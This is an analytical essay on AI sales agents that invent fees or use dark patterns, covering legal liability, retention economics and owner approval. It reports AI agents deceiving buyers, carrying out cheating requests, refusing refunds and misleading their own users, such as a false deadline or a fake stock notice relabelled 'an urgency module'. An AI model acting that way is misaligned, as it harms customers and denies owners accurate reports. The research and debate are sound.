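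In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told customers because it was part of the airline's website, and ordered the company to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

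The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The fitness company would face the same difficulty if it argued that its customers could have read the contract.

The decision does not bind English or American courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly, explaining neither why it was not liable nor how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's claim also depended on a lack of reasonable care, and Rivers did not say how much care would have been enough. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might therefore have a better defense. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects English courts to reason similarly, but considers the necessary level of oversight unsettled.

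*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling against Google, whose AI summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich rejected Google's defense that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable. The publishers were not Google's customers in the case, so the ruling only indirectly supports a claim by someone misled about a fee.

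The fitness company could also argue that its agent had no authority to introduce a fee, but that would mean the customer never owed the £45. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that the argument also leaves open whether she reasonably relied on what she read in a channel the company had provided.

### American law and California's AB 316

The FTC generally does not have to prove intent to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair, because the American tests for both concern the practice's effect on customers. When the agency announced a series of AI cases in September 2024, its then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law*. Those cases concerned companies that used AI deceptively or sold AI tools for deception, so they did not settle who is liable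 when an agent invents a lie on its own.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and according to Baker Botts it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Under AB 316, the plaintiff must still prove a claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. If the fitness company were American, it could argue that nobody would have predicted a closing fee.

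How well this works depends on how precisely the company had to foresee the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, criticizes developers' argument that a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was new or obscure. The same reasoning would apply to lost money. The company only needed to foresee that an agent told to raise renewals might mislead customers, not to predict this particular fee. The published experiments with profit-seeking agents would make that risk hard to deny.

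### When the law requires knowledge

Some offenses and penalties do depend on what people knew, or on what they did to prevent the harm.

| Type of liability | What matters about the company or person | The false closing fee |
|---|---|---|
| UK: civil enforcement for false information | Nothing about their knowledge | The company is liable |
| UK: criminal offense of misleading customers | Whether the company took all reasonable precautions | Probably guilty, since it took none |
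| UK: criminal offense of falling short of professional diligence | Knowledge or recklessness | Probably guilty if nobody considered the risk |
| US: FTC order to stop a deceptive practice | Nothing about their knowledge | The company is liable |
| US: civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule | Knowledge, actual or fairly implied by the circumstances | Uncertain until complaints arrive |
| Fraud | Usually knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about it | Hard to prove if no employee knew |

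Reed Smith's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 in force now* explains that most of the British offenses are strict liability, meaning that prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind. The company can defend itself by proving that the offense resulted from a mistake, an accident, another person's act or something else beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Records of the testing and monitoring that the CMA recommends would help prove diligence, but even a careful company might struggle to call the fee an accident, since the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given.

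The professional diligence offense does require knowledge or recklessness, but the act defines recklessness broadly. A trader who never considers whether a practice meets the standard of professional diligence counts as reckless, even if they had no reason to suspect a problem. An owner therefore cannot escape this offense by ignoring how the agent raises renewals.

Other crimes are harder to apply to an AI agent's conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* explains that American law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work for its benefit, while English law can do so when a senior manager commits the crime while acting within their authority. Both require a human with a guilty mind. If no employee knew about the closing fee, a fraud charge would probably fail even though the company kept the £120,000, which rewards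 owners for not finding out what their agents do.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, a 2024 draft by Ayres and Balkin, warns that rules based on intent might shield the use of AI from liability. They propose objective standards, such as the negligence test of what a reasonable person would have done. The British definition of recklessness is close to such a standard. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue instead that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

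Criminal liability for price fixing could fall unevenly. *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under US Antitrust Laws?* (2023) considers a case in which one company's AI proposes a cartel to a competitor's human pricing manager, who agrees. It argues that both companies and the manager would be criminally liable, but it does not name any individual at the AI's company as liable.

In practice, a company can also claim ignorance only for a limited time. Suppose the lie about the fee brings in £10,000 a week, and a customer's complaint reaches a manager after three weeks. If the manager does nothing and the lie continues for another nine weeks, the company earns £30,000 before the complaint and £90,000 after it, and it can no longer claim that nobody knew about the lie when it earned the £90,000.

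### Reasoning logs as evidence of intent

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store it. Soltes told Boles that such logs can sometimes be read as resembling *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires. Suppose the fitness company's log contains the sentence "There is no closing fee, but mentioning one should make her stay." That sentence would be powerful evidence of fraud if it appeared in a human employee's notes.

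A log that read "Contracts like this usually have a closing fee" would instead suggest a mistake. Chatbots sometimes invent a rule to fill a gap, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses a support bot that made up a subscription policy for Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. The customer loses £60 either way, and both statements are false under the British rule. Whether the falsehood was a mistake matters mainly for fraud and for the size of a penalty.

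Logs are weaker evidence than a human confession. The reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer, and some decisions have no written reasoning. In Soltes and Jung's experiment, agents had to pay for the computing they used to reason. At first they weighed refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without review. A prosecutor who examined one of the later refusals might find no reasoning in the log, even though the customer was treated as badly as if the agent had written its reasons down.

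A clear log proves only what the agent wrote, and a court would still have to decide whether to attribute that to the company. If nobody read the log, the company did not know about the lie in the ordinary sense. But the company would find it harder to claim that it could not have found out, because the evidence was on its own servers. A rule that relied heavily on logs would give companies a reason to delete them, unless regulators required companies to keep them.

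### Whether managers should answer for the agent

Soltes suggests that the simplest solution may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible for its actions, on the assumption that they will supervise it. But he notes that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a person must be involved in every decision.

The time needed depends on how many chats the manager has to read. At three minutes each, reading all 10,000 cancellation chats would take 500 hours. Reading ten chosen at random would take half an hour, and since the agent mentioned the fee in 40% of the chats, the manager would have less than a 1% chance of missing it. Sampling is much less effective for rare tactics. If the agent mentioned the fee to only one customer in a hundred, perhaps those who had described money trouble, a manager who read ten chats would miss it about nine times in ten. The manager would have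 to look specifically at vulnerable customers' conversations.

Under existing British law, a company officer is also guilty if the company commits one of these offenses with the officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect. The officer can face up to two years in prison. The act counts directors and managers as officers, but English courts have read similar wording to mean people with real power over company policy, so the supervisor of a chat team might not qualify. Prosecutors can also charge anyone else whose act or omission caused the company's offense, which might include the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

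Responsibility could easily fall on the wrong person. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees, mostly in its branches, for cheating to meet goals that their superiors had set. A supervisor who can read an AI agent's chats but cannot change its renewal target is in a similar position. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever chose the target and could switch the agent off.

Managers may also supervise an AI less carefully if they think of it as a colleague. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the study presented AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The CMA's comparison with an employee is a sound basis for deciding who is liable, but it could be a poor way to explain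 the technology to the people checking it.

### Sharing the loss with the supplier

Suppose the fitness company bought its agent from a vendor, which built it on another developer's model. The customer can still claim from the fitness company, which may then want the vendor or the developer to bear some of the cost.

The most detailed British analysis is the legal statement on AI harm that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the group thinks the developer, the business using the AI or both would be highly likely to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.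 The fitness company would therefore have a stronger claim against a vendor that sold an agent specifically to prevent cancellations than against the developer of a general-purpose model, since the vendor should have foreseen how such an agent might lie.

The statement does not bind courts, and few cases have tested it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also limited it to harm that is not deliberate. An invented fee is hard to classify, because the company never intended it but the agent may have chosen it for its effect. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a chatbot's false statement could make a company liable for fraud if the company adopted the statement as its own. A company that learned about the fee and left the agent running might have done so.

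*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the statement leaves two questions open: how to treat agents that act on their own over many steps, and how to divide responsibility when several AI systems contribute to the damage. Both could arise here. For instance, one system might predict which customers will give in, and another might write the message about the fee.

Customers would struggle to claim from the developer instead of the fitness company. American law can hold everyone in a product's supply chain liable without proof of carelessness, but usually requires such proof for services, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). British no-fault product liability covers physical harm, so it would not help a customer whose only loss was £60 in subscription fees.

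If the vendor contributed to the lie, the fitness company might recover part of what it paid to customers. Mills & Reeve gives the example of a hospital trust that cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, but can seek a contribution from the developer. The comparison is imperfect because a fitness company does not owe its customers the special duty that a hospital owes its patients. The vendor should pay more if it had instructed the agent by default to mention closing fees, and less if it had warned the company to add a price list and the company never did.

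A contract can settle much of this in advance. If the vendor earns £10 for each customer it retains, the closing fee brought it £20,000. The contract could require the vendor to return that money and share the cost of refunds whenever its agent misstates a client's terms. The vendor would then have a reason to look for invented fees, and it can search conversations from all its clients, while the fitness company sees only its own.

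## Whether lost customer trust makes exploitative selling unprofitable

Customers who feel cheated, for example by an invented closing fee, may leave and take their future payments with them. This makes a tactic unprofitable only if it loses more future business than it brings in now. Even then, the prospect of losing customers restrains a profit-maximizing agent only if the owner counts future business when judging the agent's work. An owner may therefore be wrong to think that the law is hardly needed to stop such tactics.

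### Three months against the long run

Suppose each subscriber earns a business a margin of *m* a month and stays from one month to the next with probability *r*. Money next month is worth slightly less than money now, so the business multiplies it by a discount factor *d*. The first payment is worth *m*, the second *mdr*, the third *m*(*dr*)², and so on, which adds up to

*m* / (1 − *dr*).

With a monthly margin of £5, a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and a 95% chance of staying each month, a subscriber is worth about £84. If an agent finds a trick that takes an extra £10 from each subscriber once, but annoys enough of them to lower the monthly chance of staying to 94%, that value falls to about £72, so the business loses about £12 per subscriber to gain £10.

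If the owner scores the agent on three months of income, the agent sees almost none of this loss.

| Scoring period | Lost margin within the period | Apparent result of the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £0.14 | £9.86 gain |
| 1 year | £2.13 | £7.87 gain |
| 3 years | £8.16 | £1.84 gain |
| 5 years | £10.83 | £0.83 loss |
| No limit | £11.99 | £1.99 loss |

The trick looks profitable for just over four years, so even an annual review would approve it.

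The loss is also greater for businesses whose customers usually stay longer. If the monthly chance of a customer staying fell from 70% to 69%, each customer's value to the business would fall by only £0.51. Businesses whose customers soon leave anyway therefore have very little to lose from cheating them.

Some tactics do not lower retention. A long cancellation process, for example, raises it, at least for a while, so any lost revenue has to come from people who realize that cancelling will be hard and never subscribe.

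### Automatic renewal at a newspaper

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, measured that cost at a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall saw a trial offer. The newspaper randomly varied whether the trial became a paid subscription by default or ended automatically. It also varied the trial's length (two or four weeks) and price (nothing or €0.99). After a two-month discount, a subscription cost €34.99 a month, and subscribers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

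| Measure | Automatic renewal compared with automatic ending |
|---|---|
| Readers who took any subscription during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Days subscribed, in the first months after the trial | 20–38% more |
| Readers who subscribed at any time over the whole period | 23% fewer |
| Total subscription revenue per reader | About 2.5 cents higher, but not statistically significant by month 16 |

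Many readers evidently stayed away because they expected, with good reason, to forget to cancel. The researchers estimate that a subscriber who wanted to leave had an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At that rate, 38 out of 100 such subscribers would still be paying six months later.

This supports only part of the argument about trust. Readers punished the newspaper, but this only roughly canceled out the gain and never pushed revenue below that of the honest offer. Miller and colleagues think automatic ending may still be better for the newspaper in the long run, since a larger readership also helps it sell advertising. By month 20, the readers offered automatic ending were subscribing significantly more, so a longer study might have found a loss in revenue too.

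The newspaper also told readers about the renewal before they signed up, which let them avoid it. People who don't realize they are joining a service can't avoid its renewal this way, so a hidden renewal would probably put off fewer customers than this one did.

An agent would have used these results differently depending on its goal. Miller and colleagues simulated rules for assigning offers to readers. The rule that maximized revenue gave automatic renewal to a large majority of readers, while the rule that maximized the number of subscribers gave it to a small minority.

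### Advertising at Google and Pandora

Showing more advertising earns money immediately, while users' annoyance builds up slowly. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google separated the two effects. For about three months, two groups of users saw different search advertisements. Both groups then saw identical pages, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. The accompanying paper, Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before.

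The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google acted on the finding by cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked for Google, report that this was good for business, but their post gives no revenue figures.

The music service Pandora ran a much longer test, with almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Pandora assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, which combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. The heaviest level delivered more than twice as many advertisements as the lightest. Over the 21 months, listeners reacted to the advertising three times as strongly as a one-month test would have suggested.

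More advertising also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. A company that sells relief from an annoyance can therefore recover part of the revenue it loses by annoying customers. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) reports a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users. The effect on subscriptions levelled off in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to do so. An agent judged after six months would have seen nearly all of the extra subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

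These results are probably close to the best case for the argument. Listeners hear every advertisement and can easily switch to another service, whereas a customer has to discover a hidden charge before resenting it.

### Forgotten subscriptions and other cases where customers stay

Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney found evidence against the argument that lost trust makes exploitative selling unprofitable. They studied what happens when a subscriber's payment card is replaced. If the old number stops working, the subscriber has to decide whether to enter the new one. If far more people leave in those months than in others, many of them had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer ‘Inertia’ Boosts Subscription Firms’ Revenues by 200%*, the economists estimated that inertia raised revenue by 14% to 200%, depending on the company.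 If subscribers stay because canceling is a bother rather than because they forget, the estimated average gain is 37%.

The data cover only people who had already subscribed, so they leave out anyone who saw the renewal terms and decided not to subscribe. As a rough check, suppose automatic renewal also reduced each company's subscribers by 23%, as it did the newspaper's. The company with the smallest gain would then have about 12% less revenue, but the one with the largest would still more than double its revenue.

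A business does not lose customers over exploitation they never notice. Many people with payment protection insurance did not know they had it, so they had no reason to leave their bank. Customers may stay even when they do notice a fee, as StubHub found when it showed fees only at checkout.

Losing a customer's trust also does little harm to a seller if that customer would have bought only once. A couple planning a wedding will probably never hire the same caterer again, so the caterer loses future sales only if the couple warns other people. Reviews help spread such warnings, but mostly about faults that customers can recognize, and a bad seller can sometimes start again under a new name.

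Other customers notice and would like to leave but have no better alternative. If only one site sells tickets to a concert, or every site adds the same fee, customers' resentment does not reduce sales. A gambler who finds it hard to stop may also return to a site that treats them badly.

Lost trust can also hurt competitors. Someone tricked by one company's free trial may refuse another company's trial, even an honest one. The first company then bears only some of the losses from the distrust it caused, so the trick is more profitable for it than for the industry as a whole.

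### AI sellers with a reputation to lose

AI agents might behave better without being told to if they knew that customers could punish them later. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a poor product as a good one made a $6 profit, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers rated their purchases, and the ratings became public after a delay.

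In each round, the researchers asked every seller to imagine that the market was about to close and that the seller's reputation would be deleted. In all five runs of the experiment, every seller said it would switch to poor products. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was hypothetical and offered only two answers, one of which matched the sellers' instruction to maximize profit. In the market itself, sellers misdescribed 26.2% of the units they listed. Deception came up more often in their written reasoning during the last three rounds, when a bad rating had little time left to matter.

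Human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

The experiment is a poor test of whether ratings work, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product, however badly its seller was rated. A seller could have made $54 a round by lying about nine poor products, compared with $16 by selling four good ones honestly. The sellers lied much less than was profitable. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might notice sooner that bad ratings don't reduce its sales.

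Sellers could also wipe their ratings and start afresh, which they did about once each per run.

A second version of the market let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit. If a product advertised as good was poor, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. The number of misdescribed products sold fell from about 46 to 14 per run. Total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, because sellers made more good products. The reported profits and buyer gains add up only if no buyer collected a deposit, so the remaining false claims either carried no deposit or went unchallenged.

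With the deposit, a lie costs the seller money in the same round as the sale, so even a seller that ignores the future has a reason to be honest. A money-back guarantee can give a real shop the same incentive.

### Letting the agent see the cost

Refund requests usually arrive within weeks of a sale, early enough to affect an agent's score. The owner should count requests rather than payouts, because an agent can reduce payouts by refusing refunds, as some vending machine agents did even though they did not need the money to win. Complaints are useful too, especially those that customers send to a regulator or their card company, since the agent cannot make these harder to file.

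The owner can see the first sign of the damage without waiting four years, though later retention shows more of it. Suppose the agent uses the £10 trick on 10,000 customers but not on another 10,000. After a month, about 9,400 of the first group and 9,500 of the second remain, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The owner can then deduct £12 per customer from the agent's score for the lost percentage point, which turns the apparent gain into a £2 loss. If customers react slowly, as Pandora's listeners did, the first deduction will be too small and the owner will need to repeat the comparison later.

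An agent rewarded for retention could make canceling harder, so the owner should count only subscribers who still use the service, as with payment per saved customer. In a small sample from the newspaper experiment, 91% of readers who chose to renew visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 49% of those who renewed by default.

The score should also include people who saw the offer and turned it down. Among readers who took the newspaper's trial, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was thirteen times as high with automatic renewal. An agent that looked only at those readers would conclude that automatic renewal had worked, although it reduced the total number of subscribers.

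Google built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so an owner would not have to run every test for months. But Hohnhold and colleagues found interface changes much harder to model than changes in advertising quality, and most dark patterns are interface changes. A safer method is to keep a small random group of customers on a plain, honest version of the site for a year or more. Collis reports in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook measure the combined effect of many experiments by keeping a group of users who see none of the changes under test. Comparing other customers with such a group can also reveal the damage from a series of small tricks, each too weak to detect in a separate test.

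A charge that customers never notice would not show up in any of these figures. A trial refund offer, as in the unfairness test, could reveal it, but only if the offer told customers exactly what they had paid for.

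## Whether business owners would approve the tactics if shown them

Refund figures and honest comparison groups help only an owner who wants to know how the agent makes its money. Some owners would stop a deceptive tactic as soon as they understood it, while others would first ask how much it earned. "The owner would approve" can mean several things, and an agent that confuses them may assume it has permission when it does not.

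### One stock notice and four questions

Suppose the owner of an online furniture shop tells an AI agent to raise sales. The agent puts "Only 3 left" on a lamp's page, though the warehouse holds 400. In its weekly report, the agent calls this "an urgency module", and the owner clicks "Approve". The agent could instead have written, "We tell buyers stock is low when it is not." The table gives the owner's likely answers to four questions under each description.

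| Question to the owner | "An urgency module" | "We tell buyers stock is low when it is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Did you order this? | In a sense, since she wanted more sales and approved the module | No |
| Do you approve of it? | Probably, since many shops have one | Perhaps not, though some owners would |
| Would you approve if customers could read this description? | Probably | No, because the notice would stop working |
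| Would you approve after legal advice? | Perhaps, if the lawyer assumes the numbers are real | No, unless she is willing to break the law |

A module that displayed the true number of lamps could have the same name, so her click shows only that she doesn't object to using urgency to sell. Vendors of such modules, which *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) calls "turnkey solutions", have little reason to put the word "false" in a product's name.

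One test is whether a tactic would still work if customers read a description of it. A false low-stock notice would fail, because it works only on people who don't know it is false. A single discount offer to a departing subscriber would pass, because it works just as well when the subscriber knows its purpose. But the test can be too strict, since a shop that haggles has a good reason not to publish the lowest price it would accept.

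Legal advice can be stricter or more lenient than the owner's own judgment. A lawyer who knew the facts would reject the false notice in both the EU and the United States, but might approve an American company's decision not to warn customers that a free trial is about to end. An owner who had felt uneasy about that decision might then go ahead with it.

The example is also hard to classify under definitions that depend on intent, such as Brignull's and the one in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026). Buyers are misled even though the furniture shop's owner intended no deception, and people disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything.

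### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

Some owners may prefer a vague instruction because it spares them from asking for something dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 597 Americans. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting every roll as a six paid 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it.

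| How participants made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the program to report, say, a one as a six, while a participant using the dial only had to turn it toward profit. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same.

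The 15% figure may make people look more dishonest than they were. The dial had seven settings, and every setting except full accuracy counted as cheating, even the one next to it. The true rolls added up to 35, so even the most dishonest participant gained only 25 cents by cheating. People might take more care when a real customer could lose hundreds of dollars, though a business owner also has far more to gain.

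People seem about as willing to ask another person to cheat as to ask a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from machines than from people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines for slightly more. An owner's instruction to "raise renewals" is also in words, but like the dial, it sets a goal and leaves the method open.

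The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the participant's instructions, reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about fairness reduced it less.

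Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Choosing not to know

An owner can also leave the agent's report unread. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the classic experiment on this kind of ignorance, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes it in detail. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. When participants knew these payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

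In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's two payoffs were swapped, in which case taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click, and 86% of them took the $6. Among people who clicked and learned that taking $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues), a later meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that generous behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points.

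Some people avoid the information without being hypocrites. Spiekermann suggests that some sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know their choice will do harm. An owner who thinks this way would probably stop the false stock notice if someone described it plainly, but has no reason to ask for a description.

Owners may also misjudge what customers would accept. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which proposers could offer another person an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in their own favor, or a coin toss between the two. Proposers estimated that 76% of recipients would consider the coin toss fair, but only 51% did. An agent that wants to know whether customers would accept a tactic if it were public should therefore describe it to some of them instead of asking the owner to imagine their reaction.

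An agent should ask the owner before it runs the trial, because an owner who has already profited from a tactic may have come to see it as fair. Spiekermann describes a similar effect in another experiment, where pairs of people did the same work at different, arbitrary rates of pay and the better-paid person divided the joint earnings. Some of these dividers later favored the better-paid worker even when dividing money between two strangers, while people who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally.

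### What designers accept and whom they hold responsible

Designers, who often build these tactics for someone else, give indirect evidence about what happens inside businesses. In *Deceptive Patterns: UX and Web Designers' Perspectives*, Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 designers in Finland. Most had strong ethical objections to dark patterns, but their employers generally had no policy on them. When designers explained why a pattern was unacceptable, they gave 30 reasons based on their own values, four about harm to the business and two about the law.

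Some of the surveyed designers still made exceptions for selling. One defended scarcity messages with "We respond to scarcity even though ethics of its use is dubious". The survey also recorded support for subtle false urgency that speeds up a purchase. Other exceptions were harmless, such as forcing users to install a security update, so accepting a "dark pattern" in this survey does not always mean accepting a trick. The designers volunteered through the researchers' networks and may care more about ethics than most designers do.

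In *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice* (2023), Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig asked 22 design professionals to create a newsletter sign-up for either a fast-fashion company or a human rights charity. The participants agreed that the client was responsible for the design. A freelancer said that refusing work is hard when "you need to eat". Those designing for the charity sometimes justified potentially manipulative designs by the good the charity would do. An owner who believes in a product could reason the same way.

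*Navigating the Gray* (Zhang-Kennedy, Keleher and Valiquette, 2024), based on interviews with 23 practitioners, reports that convention and legal compliance also influence which privacy designs they use. According to *Deception at Scale*, deceptive design becomes almost inevitable when a company measures success only by business results. An owner can therefore believe she only set a target, while the designer believes the client chose the method. If an AI agent replaces the designer, the owner also loses someone who might have objected.

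### How much of the owner survives in the instructions

An agent might use the way its owner writes to infer what she would approve. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could sell the car elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing $4,000. Everyone had the same goal of capturing as much of that sum as possible, and could test their instructions before submitting them.

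The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in results. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote them explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Imas and colleagues compare instructions to an incomplete contract, because no owner can cover every situation in advance. The study measured prices, not honesty, but instructions about selling tactics are incomplete in the same way. An owner who forgot to mention stock notices could write the same instructions as one who hoped the agent would invent some.

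The records of real firms don't settle the matter either. Amazon's executives had read plain warnings about accidental Prime sign-ups and kept the pages, but they denied that the pages were deceptive. Wells Fargo's board learned the scale of the false accounts so late that its earlier silence is weak evidence of what it would have approved. Managers who knew more kept the sales goals. The banks that sold payment protection insurance defended their past sales in court, but they had lawyers advising them.

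An agent cannot assume it knows whether its owner would approve a harmful tactic. It may not have a single owner to ask. At Amazon, for example, the department that ran Prime and the one that designed Prime's pages would have given different answers.

### Obeying the instructions or asking first

On one view, an agent should follow its instructions literally and use any lawful tactic the owner hasn't ruled out. The best argument for this is accountability. The owner knows the business, bears the losses and answers to courts and customers, while nobody has given the agent the authority to decide how many discount offers are too many. Owners can also predict what such an agent will do.

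But an instruction to raise sales specifies almost nothing about how to do it, and this position treats whatever the owner didn't forbid as permitted. It gives the most freedom to owners who keep their instructions vague. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that when an agent plans over many steps, its user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and its developer may not have foreseen it. Calling that path the owner's order attributes to her a decision she didn't make.

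If an agent asks before using a tactic, an honest owner can refuse and a dishonest one can't later claim she didn't know. But asking takes time. If the agent tests 200 changes a week and each question takes two minutes, the owner spends more than six and a half hours a week answering. She could instead approve ten kinds of tactic in 20 minutes, but a category such as "stock notices" has the same weakness as "an urgency module".

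The agent may also describe the choice badly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations by agents that could consult their user with negotiations by agents that had only written preferences. Across 11,200 runs with eight models, the agents that could consult earned 13.7% more on average. When the user talked with the agent at the start and was passive afterwards, the gain was about half as large, so an owner may get much of the benefit without constant questions.

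Agents with a user also committed roughly twice as much misconduct toward the other side, and they misled or pressured their own user in 14.3% of games. One told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The misconduct persisted when the user sent only neutral stock phrases, and it did not correlate with better results. The users were simulated, and some of the false statements may have been mistakes, but an owner's approval means little if the agent has misdescribed what she is approving.

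A good question would state the awkward fact so the owner can't miss it: "The page would say 3 lamps are left. We have 400. I'll leave the notice out unless you tell me to add it." Vu, who led the meta-analysis on willful ignorance, warns that moralizing can encourage people to look away and suggests making the ethical option the default. The agent's question follows that advice because it doesn't moralize, and the false notice doesn't run if the owner ignores the message.

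She may still answer "Add it." Her decision is now informed, but buyers are no better off.

### Refusing what a decent owner would refuse

An agent can also ask itself what a decent owner would refuse, as good employees do all the time. A new shop assistant doesn't ask whether to lie about the stock, and most owners would be alarmed by one who asked. This approach saves time and protects honest owners who never thought to forbid a trick.

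This standard is weak because decent people disagree about which tactics are acceptable. The Finnish designers mostly rejected dark patterns, but some accepted subtle false urgency. An agent with a sales target might also imagine a lenient owner because that would help it meet the target. If the real owner insists on the false notice, the agent must decide whether her answer overrides the imagined owner's. The standard is only a default if her answer prevails; otherwise, the agent is protecting customers against its owner.

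Some people think an agent should refuse to deceive customers even when the business owner approves, because the customers never agreed to her mandate and her consent cannot make deceiving them acceptable. Human agents in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues often refused to cheat even when refusing left them worse off. A business that replaces such people with an obedient machine removes a safeguard its customers had. Anthropic partly follows this approach by forbidding the use of its models against users.

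Deciding how far the protection should extend is difficult. An agent that refused to make any sales offer a customer might regret would be useless to a shop and irritating to many customers. Its mistakes would also be repeated widely, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. If it refused to use a lawful tactic whose harm is disputed, it would be overruling a business owner who is legally responsible for the decision and may know the customers better.

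The approaches differ most when the owner has said yes.

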